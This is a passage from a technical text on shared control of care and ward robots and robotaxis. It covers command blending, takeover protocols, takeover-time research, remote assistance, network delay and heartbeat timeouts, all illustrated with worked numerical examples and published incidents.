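Suppose the ward robot is heading for a drip stand. The operator steers 30 degrees to the left of the stand and the machine steers 30 degrees to the right, both at 1 metre per second. Either command alone would take the robot safely past it. With α = 0.5, the sideways parts cancel and the forward parts remain, so the robot drives straight into the stand at 0.87 metres per second.

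Changing the weight doesn't help much. If the robot needs to turn at least 20 degrees to clear the stand, every α between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to a collision. Outside that range, one party effectively has sole control. Zhou and colleagues' formula would set α to 0.95 and turn the robot 28 degrees to the right. The robot would miss the stand, but the formula would overrule an operator who may have gone left because she saw a child on the right.

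Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to the machine reducing everything it has computed to one best route before the weighted sum combines it with the operator's command. The machine therefore can't offer its second-best route when the operator prefers that one. He proved that a weighted sum gives the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator when each party has only one plausible route, but generally not when either has several.

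The proof doesn't show how often this matters. It compares blending with the best solution in Trautman's own model, and blending can fall short of that without causing a crash. But the drip stand example shows the problem without the proof, and hospital corridors are full of obstacles that can be passed on either side.

His remedy is to keep every safe route as an option and score each one for quality and for agreement with the operator's choice. Suppose the right-hand route scores 0.6 for quality and the left-hand route 0.4, but the operator is already steering along the left-hand route. The left-hand route then scores 1 for agreement, and the right-hand route scores 0.14.

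left: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

right: 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.08

The robot goes left. If the operator had steered straight at the stand, both routes would have matched her command equally well, and the robot would have gone right. Trautman ran no experiments, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that others have since applied his framework to wheelchairs.

A simpler protection is to apply the safety filter to the combined command. Checking the two commands separately would approve both, even though their sum could drive the robot into the drip stand. With the filter, the robot may still get stuck in front of the stand. Another option is to stop blending when the two commands pass an obstacle on opposite sides, and use only the operator's command.

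### Choosing a command without settling on a goal

Javdani and colleagues removed the fixed weight differently in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). For each movement the robot could make next, their system calculates the remaining cost of reaching every goal, averages those costs using each goal's current probability, and chooses the movement with the lowest average. It does this instead of picking the most likely goal and then blending commands. The cost can include a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

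The table applies this to the cup and the dressing kit, using illustrative times.

| Next movement | Seconds left if she wants the kit | Seconds left if she wants the cup | Average at 50% each | Average at 79% kit, 21% cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, between the two | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Towards the kit | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Towards the cup | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

When each object is 50% likely to be her goal, a system that waited until it was confident would give no help. This one moves the gripper forward, which is useful whichever object she wants, and it turns towards the kit once the kit's probability passes 75%. It would also avoid the drip stand, because driving into the stand would be harmful whatever her goal.

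The word "hindsight" refers to the calculation's simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known right after the next movement. This keeps the calculation fast enough to run continuously, but the robot never moves in order to find out what the person wants, since on that assumption it will learn this anyway.

*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls methods that compute the shared command by optimisation "indirect blending". These methods handle uncertainty better than a weighted sum does, but they are harder to explain to the operator because no single number accounts for the robot's departure from the operator's command.

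### Feeling the machine's command in the handle

Under *haptic shared control*, the machine pushes on the operator's handle, and the robot follows the handle. A simple version works like a spring:

force on the handle = stiffness × (position the machine suggests − actual position)

With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, an operator whose handle is 3 centimetres from the suggested position feels a push of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. She can yield to the push or overcome it. The stiffness sets the balance between human and machine, as α does in a weighted sum. Farhadi and colleagues also list systems that do the reverse, adjusting α according to how hard the person pushes.

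The main advantage is that the operator feels a disagreement as it happens. In the drip-stand example, the handle would pull to the right as she steered left, and she could resolve the disagreement by hand. The robot would still hit the stand if the two forces balanced in the middle, but she would know that something was opposing her.

In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), participants controlled two robot arms through two handles, and at times the machine took over one arm completely. Pop-up messages announced this, but participants who were concentrating on the camera view overlooked them, and minor struggles for control followed. The handle of the assisted arm also moved with the robot, which gave the operator a physical sign of the takeover.

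The machine's force needs a limit low enough for the weakest user to overcome. A healthy operator can easily resist three newtons, but a patient with weak hands may not be able to.

### Faster with help, but less in control

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the fullest recent comparisons. Fourteen people used a gamepad to steer a simulated arm, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The machine's commands came from a pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the "takeover" method, any touch of the controls set α to zero, and the model resumed when the person let go.

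| | Model alone | Person alone | Equal blend | Weighted by agreement | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Workload, simulation (0–100) | – | 49.0 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Workload, real arm (0–100) | – | 53.8 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, people and the model together did far better than either did alone. In simulation, blending their commands equally was no better than unaided control, probably because one task required people to keep moving against the model's commands, and in an equal blend the two can cancel out. Of the 13 people who ranked the methods on the real arm, six ranked takeover first and none ranked unaided control first.

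These participants wanted help, but in other studies people gave up speed to keep control. On easy tasks where the machine's prediction was right, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants preferred the timid mode, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Gopinath and colleagues asked 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to adjust the help they got while steering a robot arm towards objects to grasp or scoop. In seven of 34 rounds, people settled on a level of help that was clearly slower than the maximum they had already tried. In 14 rounds, they chose a level that made them switch joystick modes more often.

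In the second round, the people with spinal cord injuries asked for more help, while the uninjured participants asked for less. Four people are too few to represent all patients, but the difference suggests that tuning a care robot on healthy volunteers is risky. It doesn't mean that disabled users always want more automation. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries in which full autonomy took much less effort, but participants were on average more satisfied with manual control at the end.

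Collier and colleagues measured the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. Their 24 participants guided an arm to a can with a joystick while the experimenters varied α without telling them the value. As the machine's share rose, performance improved but the sense of agency fell, even though the arm moved only while the person was moving the joystick and the machine influenced only the arm's direction.

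Help doesn't always have this drawback. Liang and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten, and the two groups with assistance rated their overall control higher (6.5 and 7.4 out of 10) than the group without it (5.8). Each person tried only one arrangement, so differences between the people in each group could explain part of the gap. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of people correcting a robot while it learned a task, blending shortened successful runs and reduced the time people spent intervening, but it had no clear effect on their workload or their opinion of the help.

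Who set the robot up also seems to matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people who considered robots for household tasks reported a strong sense of agency over a robot that acted on its own, as long as they had programmed it themselves. Involving a third party affected their sense of agency. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred robots that gave them more control.

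The results conflict less than they seem, because people accept help when a task is hard and the machine is usually right, and mind it more when they could have managed alone. Takeover did well on both counts, since the model worked when people left it alone and they had full control when they intervened. For a ward robot, the hospital could set an upper limit on α for each task and let the operator choose any value below it.

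### Who was in charge of a blended command

If a ward robot hits a drip stand while combining the operator's command to steer left with the machine's command to steer right, it has executed neither command as given. The operator can truthfully report her command, and the manufacturer can show what the machine commanded.

Control authority depends on whether the operator can stop the robot and remove the machine's share of the command, not on the value of α. An operator with a 10% share has authority if the robot stops when she releases the joystick and she can remove the machine's share with one squeeze of a grip, while an operator with a 70% share who can do neither does not. A site that uses blending should therefore name one person who can end it at any moment, and treat the machine's contribution as help that this person has accepted. Treating it as accepted help is fair only if she can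 tell that the machine is helping and where it is steering.

The display should show the goal the system has inferred, the machine's current share of control and any strong disagreement between operator and machine. When the machine's share is causing a problem, "assist steering right" is more useful to an operator than "assist 50%". People appear to want this kind of information. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared several interfaces with 25 participants, and for each of two tasks only three participants preferred a version without visual or auditory feedback.

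Afterwards, investigators need to be able to replay the moment with each command on its own. The table shows what the log would have to contain for the drip stand, assuming the robot does not filter the commands after adding them together.

| Logged item | Example entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's raw command | 30° left, 1 m/s | Whether her command alone was safe |
| Machine's raw command | 30° right, 1 m/s | Whether the machine's command alone was safe |
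| Inferred goals and probabilities | Bed 12, 90%; bed 14, 10% | Why the machine steered that way |
| α, and the rule that set it | 0.5, fixed by the manufacturer | Who chose the weight |
| Command after blending, and after any filter | Straight ahead, 0.87 m/s; no filter | Whether combining the commands caused the collision |
| Measured movement | Straight ahead, 0.86 m/s | Whether the robot did what it was told |
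| Display and handle force | "Assist on"; no force | What the operator could have known |

Here the replay shows that neither command was at fault, because each would have missed the stand on its own. The fault lies in averaging them, and so with whoever chose a fixed weight and left out the filter. A log that kept only the final command would show the robot driving straight ahead under the operator's supervision, and she would probably get the blame.

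Researchers already record much of this. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) logged users' inputs and the forces they felt. Collier and colleagues proposed the angle between the user's command and the executed one as a rough, continuous indicator of lost agency. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) used a similar measure, one minus the average cosine of the angle between the human and robot commands. Either measure could trigger an alert when it stays high for more than about a second.

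A low figure is harder to interpret. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they weren't in control. Their commands matched the machine's almost perfectly, so someone reading only the logged angles would think they had chosen the route. Precise timestamps can help. If the machine's command turned first each time and the operator's turned a moment later, she was probably following the machine.

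## Handing control over and taking it back

When a person and a machine blend their commands, both influence the robot throughout. *Switching* gives control to one of them at a time, which makes it clearer who is in charge, but each transfer of control is risky. A *takeover* is a transfer of control from the machine to a person. The machine can request a takeover, or a person can start one without a request.

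### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the ward robot is reaching over bed 12 with a dressing kit when the AI planner loses track of a drip line. The robot stops its arm and sends the remote operator a request to take over. The table lists the steps of a sound protocol in order, with illustrative messages and times.

| Step | On the ward robot | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The console sounds a tone and flashes | The operator is watching another robot and doesn't notice |
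| State and hazard summary | "Robot 3, bed 12, arm halted, holding kit. Drip line near the arm, position unknown" | She takes control and pulls out the line |
| Time remaining | "Arm withdraws in 40 seconds" | She rushes, or finishes another job first |
| Acceptance | She holds down a "take control" button | The robot gives control to an empty chair |
| Confirmation | The robot switches, then her screen shows "You have control" | She and the planner each leave the robot to the other |
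| Fallback | If nobody accepts, the robot alerts the ward nurse and draws its arm back over its base | The arm stays over the patient indefinitely |

The robot needs measurable reasons to send the alert. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists several that researchers have used, including the model's uncertainty about its next action, a scene unlike anything in its training examples, and a task that needs unusual precision. If the robot sends alerts too readily, operators start to treat them as false alarms.

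According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the summary should cover the robot's state, the hazard, the current task, the system's limitations, the actions available and the time left to respond. Designers could easily forget the limitations. The operator also needs the live camera feed so that she doesn't have to rely on the planner's account alone.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) offers a simple model for showing the time remaining. In its driving experiment, a countdown showed when the automation would stop driving, and people could take control at any point by pressing a button on the steering wheel. On the ward robot, the fallback should start when the countdown ends, so that the robot is never left uncontrolled.

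The operator has to accept control deliberately, or she could take it by accident when she leans on the joystick. The system can also check that she is looking at the screen, as Panagopoulos and colleagues did with a webcam, but this doesn't show whether she understands the scene.

### Who has control now?

Confirming a handover helps prevent mistakes about who has control. Suppose the operator presses the button and her screen changes to "manual" at once, but the network loses her acceptance. She believes she is steering, while the planner still has control. The opposite error occurs if the planner gives up control as soon as it sends its request, because nobody is controlling the robot while the operator is still reading the summary. Pilots guard against both errors by saying aloud who has the controls and having the other pilot repeat it.

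The confirmation can get lost too, and so can any message sent to confirm it. More messages never remove the doubt completely, so the designer has to keep the robot safe while it is unclear who has control. The ward robot can hold its arm still from when it asks for help until the new holder's first deliberate command arrives. If no command arrives within five seconds (an illustrative figure), the robot withdraws the arm. The log should record who held control, when it changed, what information the recipient had and whether she took over.

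*Mode confusion* is a related error, in which a person knows they have control but is wrong about what the machine will do with a command. Slides by SA Technologies, a human-factors company, give the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an illustrative approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as they intended.

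The ward robot has the same weakness if one joystick moves both the wheels and the arm. An operator who thinks she is backing the robot away from the bed might drag the arm across the bed. The screen should show what the next command will do, perhaps with an arrow on the part that will move, because a small "arm mode" label is easy to miss.

Switching control can also cause a jolt. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues studied operators who wore gloves to take over a robot's hands from a learned model. If the robot was gripping a drill and the operator's hand was open, switching directly to the glove made the robot's hand snap towards the open position, which could make it drop the drill. Their method copies only the movement the operator makes after the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still until the operator's hand moves. Compared with direct switching, this cut the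 sudden change in commands by 99.8% and grasp failures by 87.5%. Only two operators tested the takeover moment, but the principle doesn't depend on their skill. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the same principle with a foot pedal that starts the takeover. A robot controlled by joystick can apply it by ignoring the stick until the operator has returned it to the centre.

### The time budget

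Even a perfect protocol takes time. A person has to notice the problem, understand it and act, and then the robot has to stop. With illustrative figures:

1 s to notice + 3 s to understand + 0.5 s to act + 0.5 s to stop = 5 s

If the robot will touch someone in 0.6 seconds, the override comes 4.4 seconds too late. Training and better alerts can't make it fast enough, because even an operator who noticed and understood the problem instantly would take a full second to act and stop the robot.

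Because stopping takes 0.5 seconds, automatic protection has 0.1 seconds to detect the danger and start braking. The scanner and safety controller in the earlier distance calculation take exactly 0.1 seconds to react, which leaves no margin. The robot should therefore already be moving slowly when it is this close to people.

The robot must therefore detect people, limit its speed and force, brake, react to collisions, keep its balance and hold its load automatically. These functions have to run on the robot, since communication delay would lengthen the response further. People can make decisions when they have five seconds or more, such as whether to retry a failed grasp, how to free a trapped sleeve or whether the patient still wants the delivery. A hospital shouldn't count a remote operator as protection against any hazard that develops in less time than she needs to respond.

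### Losing track while the machine works

The three seconds for understanding are the least certain part of the budget, because a person who has only been watching may have lost track of what is going on. Psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an automated expert system, which then failed. People with lower *situation awareness*, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from switching from working through the task to passively receiving the results.

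If they are right, giving the operator some of the decisions, such as which way the ward robot approaches each bed, will help more than adding information to her screen. The experiment measured decisions in a navigation task, so it doesn't show how many seconds someone would need to understand a robot arm. It does suggest that telling supervisors to pay attention isn't enough, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 also showed.

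A distracted supervisor may also never react. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), on training robots from human corrections, assumes that a supervisor steps in once the robot's accumulated errors pass a threshold. This threshold is higher for a distracted supervisor than for a focused one, so a distracted supervisor responds only to critical errors or not at all. The paper assumes this pattern rather than measuring it, but it is a more realistic basis for design than one fixed reaction time.

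### How long takeovers take

Most of the measurements come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

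Drivers who had a 60-second countdown had the longest average takeover time. Drivers who have more time use more of it, so a long takeover time may mean they checked their mirrors before acting. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found when they compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
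| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five took place in a real car. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results can't establish a safe time budget, because accidents depend on the slowest responses and a fast response can still be a bad one.

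Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They proposed measuring the *takeover buffer*, the time left over once the driver has taken control:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The buffer should be small but positive. A negative buffer means that the automation has reached its limit before the driver is ready.

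Many drivers can have negative buffers even when the average takeover time is within the budget. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, about one driver in 12 would need more than seven seconds, a common time budget in experiments.

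Takeovers on real roads can be much faster than in experiments. Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were probably professional testers who were already watching the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

A driver who responds quickly may not understand the situation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to press the mode switch and look back at the road. But awareness did little to help predict when they would make their first conscious input.

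*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent set of road data, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. The paper reviews 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. 65.6% of the time, drivers who braked or steered began before the automation had disengaged. So when a person starts the takeover, a robot should yield at their first deliberate movement of the controls and show its summary afterwards.

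Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. They calculated the *time to collision*, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the change of control than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the change.

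This shows that danger often peaks after the person has taken control, so automatic collision protection should stay on throughout the takeover. Taking over may not have made matters worse, since the gap was already shrinking and nobody knows what the automation would have done if it had kept control.

### From cars to other robots

The direction of these effects probably carries over to robots better than the number of seconds does. A nurse holding a dressing will presumably take over more slowly, as a driver holding a phone does, and an audible alert should help an operator who is looking at another screen. Practice should help too, so hospitals should rehearse takeovers.

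The takeover times found in driving research depend on conditions that most robot operations lack. A driver faces the road, sits within reach of the controls and has usually practised the task for years. A remote operator may be watching eight robots and has to work out which one needs help, where it is and what it is holding. If she needs ten seconds to understand a new scene, as in the earlier example, a time budget taken from driving research would leave her unprepared nearly every time.

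A hospital ward robot can usually stop in a corridor and wait for its operator, which a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely do. Where standing still is safe, the robot should stop before handing over control, so the operator can take as long as she needs. The time available for a takeover is critical mainly for robots that can't safely stop, such as one supporting a patient's weight. These robots need a way to end the task safely and automatically, without a takeover.

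### When is switching worth the cost?

A takeover interrupts the person and can go wrong, so it is worth doing only if human control is sufficiently better. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, turned this trade-off into a rule. Their model uses matrices, but single numbers are enough to show how it works when the machine has control:

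- *D* is the advantage of human control, meaning the amount by which it would lower future costs.
- *h* is the cost of a takeover to the person, such as the effort of switching attention.
- *a* is the cost of the machine requesting a handoff.
- *p* is the probability that an override takes effect when the machine hasn't requested a handoff. Banik and Hovakimyan call it override propensity, and say that trust and workload influence it.

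The person can wait or take over, and the machine can keep control or request a handoff. The table gives the expected loss for each combination, counting the loss from simply waiting as zero.

| Person | Machine | Expected cost compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Keeps control | 0 |
| Waits | Requests a handoff | a |
| Overrides | Keeps control | h − p × D |
| Takes over | Requests a handoff | h + a − D |

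In the third row, the person pays *h* whether or not the override takes effect, and gains *D* with probability *p*. Overriding is therefore at least as good as waiting when h − p × D ≤ 0, which rearranges to

D ≥ h / p

Suppose h = 1, a = 4 and D = 4.

| Override probability | Wait | Override | Agreed handoff | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | Wait |
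| p = 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | Override |

The advantage of human control is the same in both rows. Only *p*, the chance that the override takes effect, has changed, which lowers the threshold *h* / *p* from 5 to 2. A low *p* may mean that the operator is overloaded or can't find the button, and the designer should fix that rather than treat it as a reason to leave the machine in charge.

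The printed rule for an agreed handoff is incomplete. According to the table, a handoff is better than an override when h + a − D < h − p × D, which simplifies to D > a / (1 − p), and better than waiting only when D > h + a. The printed rule includes only the first condition.

The effect appears with the values in Banik and Hovakimyan's own test, which are h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and a starting *p* of 0.3. If D is 0.4, it is above a / (1 − p), which is 0.29, but below h / p, which is 1, so the printed rule prescribes a handoff. A direct comparison gives losses of 0 for waiting, 0.18 for overriding and 0.1 for the handoff, so waiting is best. A handoff would be worthwhile only if D were above 0.5.

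The gap comes from a proof in *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier paper by Banik and Hovakimyan. The proof compares a handoff with an override but never with waiting. In the example, neither party can lower the cost by changing only its own choice, but both would be better off if the person waited and the machine kept control. The gap matters only when D is below h / p, because above that level any handoff that beats an override also beats waiting. The simplest correction is to calculate all the costs and choose the option with the lowest.

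Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated four-rotor drone that only had to change its altitude. A second automatic controller took the place of the human, and they set *p* by hand without calibrating it on people.

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Their switching rule | 40.5 |
| Human controller only | 43.2 |
| Autonomous controller only | 45.6 |
| Switching whenever the error passed a threshold | 55.3 |

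These totals give savings of 6% over the human controller and 11% over the autonomous one. The paper's conclusion states 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results. The most useful result may be that switching on error alone gave a higher total than never switching (last row). A robot that summons its operator after every small deviation could have the same problem, but only a test with real operators would show how often.

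### Giving control back

Returning control to the machine needs the same care as taking it away. As after a stop, the planner has to make a new plan, and the operator should keep control until it has done so and accepted the task. Her screen should then confirm the change. Letting go of the joystick shouldn't count as handing back control, because she may have let go to answer a phone.

*Body and Soul* (2026) provides some evidence of what goes wrong. One AI model supervised another that was controlling a robot, and could take over or tell the other model to try again. In 11 cases, the robot failed a task with the supervisor that it had completed without one, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of these, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. An audit of 25 takeovers from an earlier set of runs found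 that the robot recovered after nine and left that part of the task unfinished after 14, while the other two were unclear. In five cases, the original model couldn't find or select its target after getting control back.

The supervisor here was a machine, so these figures don't predict how well people would do, but a person can also hand back control with the robot in an equally awkward state. If the remote operator moves the drip line and leaves the arm at an angle the planner has never encountered, the planner should be able to decline the task. The robot then stays still under her control, and she either moves the arm to a position the planner has encountered before or finishes the delivery herself.

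## Controlling robots from a distance

The ward robot's remote operator may be in another city, with only camera pictures and a network link. In *remote driving*, she sends motion commands, such as steering and braking, and the robot follows them. In *remote assistance*, she sends information or advice, and the robot decides what to do with it.

### Who holds authority over a robotaxi

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles what their remote staff do. Most replied that staff only advise. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, and follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described similar arrangements.

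Tesla is the exception. According to its reply, staff normally send advice, new waypoints or short nudges, but may drive the car themselves as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and its driving system grants them access, and they can't drive faster than 10 mph (16 km/h).

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sends | Steering, speed, braking | An answer, an approval, a suggested path |
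| Who chooses the movement | The person, within the safety limits | The driving software |
| What delay does | The command acts on a scene that has changed | The advice may be stale, but the robot can check the scene again |
| If the person goes silent | The robot has lost its driver | The robot carries on, waits or pulls over |

A remote driver holds control authority because the robot accepts her commands, but a remote adviser doesn't, because the software may reject the advice. A company that offers only remote assistance therefore can't claim that its staff can override the robot.

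Some tools fall between the two. Waymo's reply describes one for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo's staff had never used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but the agent does much of what a driver does, choosing when the car moves and which way it turns.

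### When advice decides the outcome

The companies' main assurance is that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows that this assurance has limits. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

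The car had formally kept authority over its own movement, but the agent's answer determined what it did. Software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer itself.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, also cites the incident as a reason to doubt the assurance. It asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Those are fair questions, but the bus was stationary, so a delay of a fraction of a second probably wouldn't have hidden its stop arms. Requiring a second agent to agree before the car moves would be a more useful protection, at least when a wrong "no" could kill a child. If each agent errs once in 100 answers and their errors are independent,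 both will err once in 10,000, though two people looking at the same poor picture will both err more often than that.

A vehicle's own software can also make the dangerous decision. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) under the car. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

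Clearing the lane is sensible after most minor crashes, but it was the wrong response here. Waymo wrote in 2026 that its cars alert staff to a possible collision in about a tenth of a second, and that they will pull over whether or not a person confirms it. But after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. A robot that may have hit a person should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or caught, even if it blocks traffic.

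### What delay costs

A robot keeps moving while a stop command is on its way. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared:

distance before the command acts = 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m

braking distance = 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m

The robot therefore travels about 1.6 metres after the operator sends the stop command. She also needs time to react, and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The last row below uses 15 km/h, the top speed of a Seoul delivery robot that weighs just under 100 kilograms (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). The delay, braking and reaction time are illustrative.

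| Speed | Travel during 0.3 s delay | Braking at 1 m/s² | Total | Total with 1 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.28 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m | 3.08 m |
| 4.17 m/s (15 km/h) | 1.25 m | 8.68 m | 9.93 m | 14.10 m |

Delay estimates have to include both directions, because the operator reacts to a picture that is already old. Motional told the senator's office that information takes 300 milliseconds to get from the car to its staff and 80 to get back. Designers should also plan for the longest delay rather than the average. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500, which adds more than half a metre of travel at walking pace.

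Delay makes steering harder. An operator who turns, sees no effect yet and turns further will swing the robot past her target. To avoid this, she can move a little and wait for the picture to catch up, or mark a path and let the robot follow it. Surgeons who operate over a network face the same problem on a scale of millimetres.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose one-way delay is typically 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels another 1.3 metres in that tenth of a second, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver but much less to an adviser who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The office acknowledges in its report that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. For advice, the larger risk is that the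 scene changes while the person is thinking, so the robot has to check it again before moving.

### When the link fails

A network that stalls for two seconds and then recovers may deliver two seconds' worth of old "forward" commands at once, so commands need an expiry time. May Mobility's reply describes controls that stop its vehicles from executing expired commands.

A command's age is hard to measure when the console's clock and the robot's clock disagree. To avoid comparing the two, the robot can stamp each camera picture with the time on its own clock, and the console can return the latest stamp with every command. The robot then subtracts that stamp from its current time to get the total delay, which is the age of the picture when the operator acted plus the time her command took to arrive.

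Heartbeat signals show that the connection is still alive even when the operator has nothing to send. The two-second default in ABB's older controllers would let a robot at walking pace travel 3 metres before it started to brake. A shorter limit causes more false alarms. Suppose the console sends ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network loses 1% of them at random:

stop after two misses in a row: 0.01² × 36,000 = 3.6 false stops an hour

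stop after three: 0.01³ × 36,000 = 0.036, or one about every 28 hours

Three missed heartbeats take about 0.3 seconds, so waiting for the third adds only 15 centimetres to the robot's travel. Networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so a site should measure its own losses, including in lifts and basements. The operator's console also needs a heartbeat from the robot, because a frozen picture of an empty corridor looks the same as a live one.

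Once the robot has detected the loss, it has to reach a safe state on its own. Motional's and Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to stop. A delivery robot halfway across a road should finish crossing if its own sensors show that the way is clear, since halting would leave it in traffic. The fallback can't rely on anything that comes over the network, such as a map or a larger AI model in a data centre. The rules for a remotely driven robot could look like this, with illustrative limits:

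```
when a motion command arrives:
    reject it if the sender does not hold control
    reject it if it answers a picture more than 0.5 seconds old
    reject it if a newer command has already arrived
    otherwise send it through the safety filter
when no heartbeat has arrived for 0.3 seconds:
    end the remote session
    carry out the stored fallback for this place
when the link returns:
    delete all waiting commands
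    stay in the safe state until someone claims control
```

If a robot calls for help and no one answers, the effect is the same as if the link had broken. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, when no specialist responds, whatever the reason.

### How many robots can one person oversee?

The standard formula divides the time a robot can run alone by the time a call takes, and adds one for the robot that is getting help. If each robot runs for 10 minutes between calls and a call takes 30 seconds:

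robots per operator = 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21

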